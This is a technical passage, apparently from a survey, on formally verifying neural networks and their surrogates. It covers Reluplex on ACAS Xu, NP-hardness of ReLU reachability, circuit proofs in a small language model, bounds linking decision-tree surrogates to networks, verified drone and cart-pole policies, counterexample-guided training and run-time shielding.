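To prove a property, researchers usually search for a violation in such a way that the search can fail only if no violation exists. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$. The hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds the input when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The steps are:

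1. Encode the model as equations: $h_1=\max(0,x)$, $h_2=\max(0,-x)$ and $y=h_1+h_2$.
2. Encode the domain: $0\le x\le 1$.
3. Encode the opposite of the property: $y>x$.
4. Ask a solver, a program that searches for solutions to such constraints, for values that satisfy all of them at once.

If the solver finds such values, $x$ is a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the property holds for every input in the domain.

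The solver can reach this conclusion by cases. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns 0). Once the solver has assigned one of these states to every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve.

| First unit | Second unit | Consequence within the domain | Can $y>x$ hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $y=x$ | no |
| inactive | active | $x=0$, $y=0$ | no |
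| active | active | $x=0$, $y=0$ | no |
| inactive | inactive | $x=0$, $y=0$ | no |

All four cases fail, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property is true. If the domain also included negative inputs, the case in the second row would allow the counterexample $x=-1$ and $y=1$.

Katz and colleagues ran queries of this kind on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five readings, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the solver ran out of time on the other four, leaving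 those queries unanswered.

### Why these queries are hard

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so every additional one doubles the number of cases, and 300 of them give about $2\times10^{90}$. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up trying every combination. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays choosing between the two cases. It starts from trial values, repairs those that break a constraint, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs. In the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest, because each split narrows the range of values other units can take.

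Formal verification of a neural network can require deciding whether some input in the domain leads to an output that meets given linear conditions. Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even those with just one layer and one output. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be confirmed quickly given the right evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No known method for solving them avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

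The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute a clause with conditions $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ as

$$1-\max\bigl(0,\,1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if any condition is true and 0 otherwise. The outputs of all the clauses add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A fast method for the network question would therefore solve 3-SAT too.

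Katz and colleagues had already published a proof along these lines, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in it. A network accepts any number between 0 and 1, and the part of the proof's network meant to exclude values other than 0 and 1 let 0.5 through. Sälzer and Lange use $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$ instead, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this gap in a later version. The original proof also used the input itself as the evidence for a "yes", but a real number can have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active units instead, because once that list is fixed, what remains is a linear problem.

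Verification can be done in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Decision trees are easier still, since each leaf is one case. The 769-node tree for Pong has 385 leaves, so checking a property of a single decision requires solving at most 385 linear problems.

### What a proof takes for granted

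A proof covers the property as written, which may not be the property that was needed. Katz and colleagues specified that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. A property can also be true but of little use. Verma and colleagues proved that their racing program's acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings. They acknowledge that these bounds don't help much in the simulator, which clips the commands.

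The domain matters just as much. Katz and colleagues describe their tiny network as returning its input unchanged, but the equations they give the solver return $|x|$. The description is correct on their domain of 0 to 1 and wrong for every negative input. A proof of the description on that domain would be valid, but it would not cover an input such as −1, where the equations give 1.

Proving a claim about what happens over time also requires a model of the environment. The ACAS Xu proofs concern single advisories, so they don't establish that aircraft following the advisories will avoid each other. To prove that, researchers would have to add equations for how aircraft move and respond, and the result would hold only where those equations are accurate. Katz and colleagues leave this to future work.

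The least visible assumption is that arithmetic is exact. Mathematical proofs rely on this, but computers round numbers. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they are sound.

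### Proving what part of a language model does

In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied both sampled checks and solver queries to a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. The model's two simple tasks were to close a quotation with the single or double mark that matched the opening one, and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. The surrogates were circuits, which are versions of a network that keep some of the connections between its components and set the others to zero.

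Somani searched for circuits on one set of prompts and scored them once on fresh prompts. Somani then added those fresh prompts to the search set for the next round.

| Round | Search prompts | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In round A, the bracket circuit was correct on all 256 search prompts but failed on 3.5% of the fresh prompts. Applied to the search prompts, the rule of three would put the circuit's error rate at no more than 1.2%, but the rule doesn't apply because Somani selected the circuit for its success on those prompts. An earlier pilot's 128 prompts were 16 prompts repeated eight times, so they provided far less evidence than 128 distinct prompts would have.

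The circuit with the perfect bracket score in round C kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, so it hardly simplified the model. The quote circuit in that round had only 17 connections and missed one prompt.

Somani also tested short programs as explanations of circuits from other researchers' models. To make a circuit easy to encode, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to its inputs and outputs, then used a solver to look for an input on which the program and the small network differ. One program for the quote task matched every example in its dataset, but the solver found a counterexample, the three-symbol input `! " !`, for which the program gave a double quotation mark and both the circuit and the small network gave a single one. This rules out the family of programs that Somani searched, though not every possible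 program. For the bracket task, the solver proved that the program and the small network agree on every input in a bounded domain.

Proving something about the larger model directly was harder because ordinary attention multiplies variable quantities together, which makes the solver's formulas nonlinear and, at this size, intractable. The training run had already used an attention rule and a unit type that are easier to encode. To simplify the formulas further, Somani removed the normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots, and then replaced the attention in two heads with short programs that select positions by their symbols and locations. Somani then adjusted only the weights that carry information into and out of those heads, keeping every other parameter frozen. A new search found a quote circuit with three connections and one of the two program heads.

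Somani then proved four properties of this circuit over the 1,280 prompts from round C:

- It gives the same answer as a reference program.
- Its answer doesn't change when irrelevant content changes.
- Removing any one connection changes some answers.
- Its answer survives small changes to its final internal values.

One can establish the match with the reference program by running all 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. The proof about small changes covers infinitely many cases. The circuit computes a score for each mark as a weighted sum of its final internal values, with weights $u_1$ for the correct mark and $u_2$ for the other. Let $m$ be the correct mark's lead. If each internal value changes by at most $\epsilon$, the lead shrinks by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The answer therefore stays the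 same whenever

$$m>\epsilon\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1.$$

This held for every prompt at $\epsilon=0.01$ and would have held for every prompt up to $\epsilon=0.015$. The four proofs took 67 seconds in total.

The proof applies to the altered model, and even there it doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. Before the replacement, switching off both heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the network had another route to most of them. That route remains, since switching off the program heads gives the same 1,256. Somani had first tried retraining the whole model after installing the programs. The model then answered correctly, but removing both programs changed none of its answers. Freezing the other parameters at least prevented training from creating a new route around the programs.

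Somani states the limits of the result. It covers only the listed prompts, and the solver found an input outside them on which the claim fails. It concerns the model's choice between two marks, not its whole vocabulary. Somani obtained a proof at this scale only for the quote task. The proof uses exact fractions while the running model rounds, but the largest difference in scores was about one part in a hundred million. Somani doesn't claim that the original model's attention works like the program.

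### Where sampled checks do better

A check only requires running the model, so it takes much less computation than a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the computation each required when searching for circuits in small image classifiers. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time. One version accepted a removal if the circuit's outputs stayed close to the network's on sampled images. The other required a verifier to prove that the outputs stayed close throughout a small region around each image. For the proof, they encoded the circuit and the network side by side with a shared input and searched for a point where the outputs differed by more than a set tolerance.

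| Images | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Sampled circuits that stay close throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 50 min | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.11 s | 17 min | 27.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 10 min | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% |

The circuits from the version with proofs stay within the tolerance in every case by construction. They were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components for CIFAR-10, compared with 16 for the sampled circuits. A circuit fails if its output differs by more than the tolerance at even one point in the region, and such a difference may not change the predicted class, so the low percentages don't mean that the sampled circuits are usually wrong.

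Waiting up to 50 minutes is acceptable for classifiers of this size, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. For many large networks, sampled checks are the only practical option.

Consistency checks can also find faults where nobody knows the right answer. The chess engines Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish play far better than any person, so people can't reliably judge their individual decisions, but they can judge whether an engine's evaluations of related positions are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* searched for positions where they weren't and found blunders in both engines that a novice could recognise.

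A similar test would work for cart-pole. Swapping left and right in the state should reverse the direction of the policy's push. A policy that fails this test treats two equivalent situations differently, although the failure may be harmless when the pole is nearly upright and a push in either direction would keep it balanced.

One failing case disproves a property, whether a solver or a simulation finds it. In the ACAS Xu study, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample on which one network differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

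## Why a proof about the surrogate does not cover the network

Decision trees are much easier to verify than networks, so it is tempting to prove a property for the tree and extend it to the network:

1. A proof shows that the tree is safe.
2. The tree chooses the same action as the network in nearly every state.
3. Therefore the network is safe.

A surrogate tree can be proven safe and closely match the network even when the network is unsafe. Suppose a drone crosses a yard in 200 steps and meets one pylon on the way. The tree always steers around the pylon and the network always flies into it, but they choose the same action everywhere else. Along the tree's route they agree in 199 of 200 states, a fidelity of 99.5%.

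A safety proof about the surrogate carries over to the network only if the two never disagree in states where that could cause an accident. A fidelity score doesn't show this, and there is some reason to expect disagreements in exactly those states. A competent network rarely gets into dangerous states, so a tree fitted to its behaviour has few examples of them and loses little fidelity by getting them wrong.

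### Horizon times disagreement

High agreement puts some limit on how much more dangerous the network can be than the tree. Let $p_N$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that the network and the tree cause a failure, such as a collision, in an episode of at most $H$ steps. Suppose both run from the same start with the same chance events, so that a gust of wind at step 30 hits both. This changes neither probability, because the chance events each policy faces still have their usual distribution.

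The two runs are identical until the policies first choose different actions. If they never do, either both runs fail or neither does. The network can therefore fail where the tree succeeds only in an episode that contains a disagreement:

$$p_N\le p_T+P(\text{at least one disagreement}).$$

The chance of at least one disagreement is no larger than the sum of the chances at each step. If $\varepsilon$ is the average disagreement rate per step, that sum is at most $H\varepsilon$, so

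$$p_N\le p_T+H\varepsilon.$$

In the pylon example, $p_T=0$, $H=200$ and $\varepsilon=1/200$, so the bound is 1, which equals the network's probability of crashing. No smaller bound that uses only these three numbers can be correct in every case.

Researchers can measure disagreement on the states that either policy visits. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is the same whichever policy is in control. The rate per step can differ because the policies may visit different states after they first disagree, but the bound holds with either rate.

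*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, gives a better-known version. It has the horizon squared because it allows a penalty at every step. A collision counts only once per episode, which removes one factor of the horizon.

### Verified trees for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to verify drones that had learned to cooperate by sending each other messages. In their main experiment, five simulated drones have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays still or moves in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within range.

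Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes to each drone's policy. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. The researchers then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a finite system with known transition probabilities. They checked 18 properties, and 16 held, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3% per episode, against a limit of 1%.

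Farooq and Iqbal state the horizon-times-disagreement bound themselves. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, it gives

$$p_N\le 0.003+200\times 0.021=4.203.$$

The bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, so it would hold for any network. A deeper tree with about 4,200 internal nodes raised fidelity to 98.3%, but that still gives a bound of about 3.4.

To show that the network meets the 1% limit, $H\varepsilon$ would have to fit into the 0.7-point margin left by the tree:

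$$\varepsilon\le\frac{0.007}{200}=0.000035=0.0035\%.$$

A rate of one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions is 600 times lower than the measured rate. By the rule of three, confirming the lower rate would take about 86,000 independent decisions with no disagreements.

Even this calculation is too generous, because 2.1% is the disagreement rate for one drone. The two runs diverge as soon as any of the five drones acts differently, which could happen in up to 10.5% of steps. The bound then rises to about 21, and the maximum allowable disagreement between each tree and its network falls to 0.0007% of decisions.

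### What the simulations add

Farooq and Iqbal therefore relied on simulation to connect the trees with the networks. They ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with PRISM's figures for the trees.

| Property | Required | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
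| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The networks and the trees match to within 0.6 percentage points on the three safety properties in the table and differ by 4.4 points on full target capture. Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety gaps all lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the 0.6-point gap in separation exceeds its interval of ±0.29. The networks probably behave slightly differently from the trees, and in this table they do better on every property.

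The simulations tested the networks directly, so their results do not depend on the fitted tree. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which is enough to put the true rate well below 1% for episodes of this kind. As with any sampled check, the result may not hold under other conditions. The drones started from random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that clustered or deliberately chosen starts could be less safe.

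The paper explains the close match on safety by where the disagreements occur. Of all disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% were in states where another drone was at most two cells away. The 7% figure is reassuring only if such close encounters are reasonably common, and the paper doesn't report how common they are. If they make up 20% of all states, a tree disagrees with its network in about 0.7% of close encounters. If they make up 1%, it disagrees in about 15% of them, seven times its overall rate.

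Nor is the 0.3% exactly a proven collision probability for the trees. PRISM analysed a simplified model, and Farooq and Iqbal list two approximations in it besides the trees' imperfect fidelity:

- At each leaf, the modelled drone takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from held-out data, and otherwise a random one. Making every leaf deterministic lowers the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%.
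- A model of all the drones together would be too large, so PRISM checks them two at a time and adds up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. The other drones in each model are random processes whose behaviour Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

Adding up the pairs is sound because it can only overstate the total, but the estimate of the other drones' behaviour could be wrong in either direction. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair and conclude that even seven drones, which form 21 pairs, would stay well below the 1% limit. But 21 such errors could add up to 1.68 percentage points, which alone would exceed the limit. The method could be checked directly for three drones, and it was accurate there, giving 0.12% compared with 0.10% for the full model.

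### Is the bound too pessimistic?

A bound of 4.2 is useless as a prediction about these drones, whose simulated collision rate is 0.2%. The worst case still matters for judging the surrogate, because the proof was meant to cover the rare cases that simulation misses, and a good average doesn't cover them. The more useful question is which step of the derivation makes the bound so loose, and what it would take to tighten it.

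Bounding the chance of any disagreement by adding up the chances at each step loses little precision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability that the first error comes at step $t$ as $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which assumes independent errors. Summing this over 200 steps with $\varepsilon=0.021$ gives $1-0.979^{200}\approx 98.6\%$, so almost every episode would contain a disagreement.

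The figure is lower if disagreements cluster in a few episodes. In the extreme case, the tree and the network disagree throughout 2.1% of episodes and never in the rest. The bound would then be $0.3\%+2.1\%=2.4\%$, still above the limit. For episodes of equal length, it can't go any lower, because the share of episodes that contain a disagreement is at least the disagreement rate per step. A fidelity of 97.9% is therefore too low to keep the bound within the limit, which leaves only 0.7 points for disagreements.

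Most of the loss comes from treating every disagreement as a collision. A drone that goes left around an empty patch of grid where the tree would have gone right has probably done no harm. Ross and colleagues account for this with the quantity $u$ from the DAgger bound. Their theorem holds for any two policies, so the tree can take the role of the expert and the network that of the imitator:

$$p_N\le p_T+uH\varepsilon.$$

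Here $u$ is the largest increase in the probability of failure when the network chooses one action and the tree takes over afterwards. The increase is small where the tree can recover from the network's choice, but near another drone it may be close to 1. The maximum is therefore not much help, but their proof also works with the average over all disagreements. For a single policy with the drone study's figures, the network would meet the limit if a disagreement raised the chance of a collision by less than one in 600 on average. That is quite plausible, but showing it requires knowing what each disagreement leads to and how often it occurs.

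In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) does this kind of calculation for return. His agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and the surrogate is a list of logical rules. He weights each disagreement by how often the network reaches that state and by how much the network's action changes the return if the surrogate acts afterwards. The result was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700 and was informative in all 15 training runs.

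The task has only 16,944 reachable states, and the method requires every transition probability and the network's action in every state. That information is also enough to compute the network's return exactly, as Garrido-Merchán does. The weighted bound is then useful for identifying which disagreements matter, but it isn't needed to establish how well the network performs.

Researchers in formal methods have found the same growth with the number of steps when comparing two probabilistic systems that behave almost alike. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes a result in which the error in an event's probability grows linearly with the number of steps and with the error per step. Such bounds can be informative. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) compares a real padlock with an ideal, unbreakable one and finds a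 difference of at most about 1% over 1,000 steps. The error per step there is about one in 99,000, whereas each drone's tree disagrees with its network about once in 48 decisions.

The bound is uninformative when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, because exact matches are so rare that $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 however small the differences are. Researchers instead have to work out how those differences grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. An imitator that has seen too little data may make corrections that destabilise a system that would have been stable if left alone.

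That result covers smooth imitators fitted only to recordings of the expert, so it doesn't apply to ordinary decision trees, whose actions jump at each threshold. For systems that are unstable to begin with, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out exponential growth in error from recordings alone. They also show that simple imitation can avoid this growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states.

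### Three ways out

If the trees flew the drones instead of the network, a proof about the trees would apply to the policy in control. Bastani and colleagues and Verma and colleagues intend their verified models to be used this way. The drones would probably complete fewer missions, since the trees did worse on full target capture. Deploying the trees would also remove only the mismatch between tree and network, and the proof would still rely on the estimated behaviour of neighbouring drones.

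If the network stays in control, researchers can instead try to prove that it chooses the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starts. The two models then behave identically from those starts, so they have the same probability of failure. Disagreements in other states don't matter, because the network never reaches them.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) offers a theorem of this type for neural controllers with an internal memory. From such a controller, it extracts a simpler one whose memory is always in one of a fixed list of states. The neural memory may drift from the intended state by up to $\eta$, and rounding may change each score by up to $\rho$. If the correct choice always leads every alternative by a margin $\mu$, both controllers make the same choice whenever

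$$\mu>\eta+2\rho.$$

A proof about the extracted controller carries over to the neural one if there is a limit on how far the two drift apart. That limit has to hold for every valid input and every length of run, so an average measured on test episodes would not be enough.

The third option is to verify the network itself instead of the surrogate. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that tools for checking single decisions are the most mature. Such a tool might prove that a drone never flies forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, but that result, like the ACAS Xu proofs, wouldn't rule out a collision over a whole episode.

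Proofs about whole episodes usually use a set of states guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. This set tends to become less precise with each step, until it may include collisions that could never happen. Splitting the starting states into smaller groups makes the set more precise but takes more computation. Farooq and Iqbal considered direct verification intractable for their drones. The tools they cite for building a model from the network's own choices handle only one agent.

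## Combining surrogates with formal methods

A proof about a surrogate is useful in practice if the surrogate chooses the actions, if it can override the network, or if another proof limits how far the network can differ from it. Researchers have studied all three approaches. Others verify the network directly and also prove that their explanations of it are correct.

### Deploying the verified surrogate

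Bastani and colleagues intended VIPER's trees to replace the networks, so a proof about a tree would cover the policy in use. In their toy version of Pong, a ball bounces without friction off three walls and a paddle at the bottom of the screen. The state is five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The paddle must meet the ball every time it reaches the bottom.

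A game could go on forever, so the property to be proved covers only one round trip: a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen must return there within a fixed number of steps. If this holds for every such start, it also holds for every later round trip, since each one begins in the upper half. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a round trip takes at most $2\times20/1=40$ steps.

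The tree's action is constant within each leaf, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so each step is one of a finite number of linear updates. Bastani and colleagues wrote all 40 steps as linear constraints, added the claim that the ball fails to return, and gave these to the Z3 solver. Z3 found the losing position mentioned earlier, where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

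Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved in less than 5 seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle makes the game easier without improving the policy, so it helps only designers who control the equipment. Both proofs also assume exact equations for the ball's motion. The researchers had no such equations for the Atari version, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses there.

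For cart-pole, the Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node decision tree keeps the pole up for ten steps, starting from any state in which all four readings lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof uses a linear approximation of the true motion and covers only 5% of a 200-step episode.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows that trees can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. The researchers used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. They selected three that had averaged at least 490 out of 500, and all three passed a ten-step check. But they could not prove any of the 21 safe for 200 steps, and they found actual episodes in which 20 of them failed by then. For one of the three high-scoring trees, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of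 including such a state, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 25 million episodes.

Keeping the pole up is also a weaker property than stability, which requires the cart and pole to settle at rest in the centre. A policy can keep the pole within its limits while the pole swings forever, and neither the extracted tree nor the network it was extracted from was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore copied a different teacher, a controller they computed from the equations of motion. The resulting tree has one test and a linear formula in each of its two leaves.

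The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. The function here is $V(s)=s^\top Ps$, whose graph is a bowl. If $V$ keeps falling throughout the region where $V(s)\le\rho$, the system can't leave that region and has to approach the target. The solver found $\rho=3.75$ in 3.9 seconds. The resulting region contains every state in which all four readings are within 0.03 of zero, a smaller box than the set of starting states in the ten-step proof. The result relies on a polynomial approximation of the motion, and it doesn't apply to any neural network because the tree's teacher wasn't one.

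Verma and colleagues also verify the policy they propose to use, but their policy is a program. They restrict their search with a sketch, a template that the program has to fit. For the racing car, the template combines if-statements with PID controllers, which set a command from the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Without the sketch, a 12-hour search found no program that could complete the race. The search also failed when the researchers left out the states that the program itself reached.

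The racing car has 29 sensors, giving it far more inputs than toy Pong or cart-pole, although its acceleration program uses only two. The proofs relate the sensor readings to the program's commands. For example, if the readings of the car's position on the track change by less than 0.006 in total, successive steering commands differ by less than 0.11. The proofs contain no equations for the car or the road, so they can't show that the car stays on the track.

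The program is slower than the network but is much less affected by faulty sensors. When readings from the two main sensors were blocked with a probability of 50% in a test on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21 metres.

Later work has extended the proofs about trees. König and colleagues report that in 2023, Schilling and colleagues followed sets of states through a tree policy in continuous time, which also covers what happens between decisions. In 2024, Jain and colleagues verified ensembles, which combine several trees. Their method uses a solver built for trees and places no limit on the number of steps.

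### Training on counterexamples

The repair of the toy Pong tree is a small manual version of a general loop, in which researchers propose a policy, try to verify it, and use any violation to improve it. VESPA automates the loop for decision trees:

1. Start with a box that contains all permitted starting states. The tree's tests cut this box into pieces, and the tree takes a single action throughout each piece. For every piece, compute a new box that contains all the states that can follow. Repeat this for up to 200 steps.
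2. If a box extends into unsafe states, use the recorded actions to trace the unsafe part back to where it came from. For cart-pole, this means going back ten steps, because no action can save the pole once it has passed the limit.
3. Train the tree further, starting about half of the episodes in those earlier states and the rest in normal starting states.
4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof reaches at least as far as before, and repeat.

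The boxes can include states that the system can't reach. Suppose a position $x$ and a velocity $v$ both lie between 0 and 1, and each step adds $v$ to $x$. The next box has $x$ between 0 and 2 and $v$ between 0 and 1. It includes the state $x=2$, $v=0$, which no run can reach, because $x$ only gets to 2 if $v$ is 1. The boxes include every reachable state, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. Where position and velocity depend strongly on each other, König and colleagues use zonotopes, which are slanted shapes that preserve this dependence. They also round every bound outwards, so their proofs cover rounding errors, unlike Reluplex's.

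The loop was tested on two tasks. In cart-pole, the tree has to keep the system within the limits for 200 steps. In a continuous version of MountainCar, it has to get the car to the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. The control runs used the same training, verification and selection, but every training episode began in a normal starting state.

| | Cart-pole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
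| Before the loop | 63.8 steps proved on average | 55.7% of starting regions proved |
| After, with counterexamples | at least 92.7 steps | all regions proved in 53 of 60 runs |
| After, control runs | at least 85.2 steps | all regions proved in 46 of 60 runs |
| Return, with counterexamples | 496 → 423 | 84 → 92 |

Much of the gain seems to come from extra training and from using the verifier to select among candidates, since the control runs also improved a lot. The counterexamples mainly sped up progress. In cart-pole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten without.

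No cart-pole run produced a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory, so the table gives only a lower bound. König and colleagues think the return probably fell because further training stopped each episode at 200 steps, while the return covers up to 500 steps.

These systems are small. Each policy was a single tree of depth 7, with at most 128 leaves, and took four inputs in cart-pole and two in MountainCar. The proofs also require exact, deterministic equations of motion.

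König and colleagues trained their trees directly on reward, so there was no network to explain. The same loop would work for a surrogate, but it could raise or lower the surrogate's fidelity to the network. In toy Pong, the added test corrected a fault in the surrogate that the network didn't have, so it may have made the surrogate more faithful. If the network has the same fault, repairing the surrogate hides that fault from anyone who reads the surrogate to understand the network.

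Trainify, a related method that König and colleagues describe, applies the loop to a neural network. It divides the state space into a finite number of cells and trains a network that receives only the cell, so the network takes one action throughout each cell. When the verifier finds a violation, Trainify splits the cells where it occurred into smaller ones and trains a new network from scratch. The resulting proof is about a neural network, but one that can't distinguish states within a cell.

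Sometimes the policy is safe and only the verifier's description of the states needs refining. Predicate abstraction groups states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For cart-pole, "is the pole leaning right?" and "is it moving right?" give four groups, and a third question can mark the unsafe states. The verifier records which groups can lead to which others under the policy. If no sequence of these transitions leads from the starting states to the unsafe ones, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

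A chain that reaches the unsafe states may be a false alarm. One link may lead into one part of a group of states while the next link starts from another part, so no single run can follow both. In that case, the verifier adds a question that separates the two parts and tries again. If a real run follows the chain, the policy has to change.

### Overriding the network at run time

A verified policy can also serve as a backup that takes over when the network is about to do something unsafe. Researchers call this shielding. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The designers need a set $K$ of safe states and a backup policy $\pi_b$, with a proof that the backup never leaves $K$ once it is there. At each step, the filter then applies this rule:

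$$a=\begin{cases}\pi^*(s) & \text{if } f(s,\pi^*(s))\in K,\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $K$, it stays in $K$ whichever line applies at each step. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be any size. Size is still a limit for $K$ and the proof about the backup, which both get harder to construct with more state variables. The filter also needs accurate sensors and an accurate $f$. If the next state is uncertain, every possible next state has to be in $K$. König and colleagues point out that shielding moves the verification problem to the shield, which has to stay in place as long as the network is in use.

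Such a filter can be restrictive. For example, Bastani and colleagues' stable tree could serve as the backup, with the region from its stability proof as $K$. But the box guaranteed to lie in that region extends only to a lean of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees), while a cart-pole episode allows up to 12 degrees. Even if the full region extends somewhat further, the filter would probably override many harmless actions. It would also need a new proof for a controller that acts in discrete time steps, because the original proof covers only a tree that acts continuously.

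How much the filter reduces performance depends on how often it intervenes. As with the tree and the network earlier, if runs with and without the filter face the same random events, they are identical until the first override. If overrides occur in 2% of 500-step cart-pole episodes, the average return can fall by at most $0.02\times500=10$. If they occur in every episode, this argument gives no useful limit, and the designers have to measure the loss.

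A backup policy doesn't have to imitate the network, so low fidelity doesn't weaken the guarantee. A surrogate that copies the network closely might make a poor backup, since it would tend to choose the same unsafe action that triggered the override. König and colleagues describe a 2020 approach by Anderson and colleagues that alternates between training a network and training a symbolic policy that can be proved safe.

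### Bounding the gap between surrogate and network

If the network acts without a filter, a proof about the surrogate needs a second proof that connects the two. For a tree and a ReLU network with discrete actions, a solver can look for this proof one leaf at a time. Take a leaf that covers the region $R$ and returns action $a$, and let $z_b(s)$ be the network's score for action $b$. For every other action $b$, the solver searches for a state that satisfies

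$$s\in R,\qquad z_b(s)\ge z_a(s).$$

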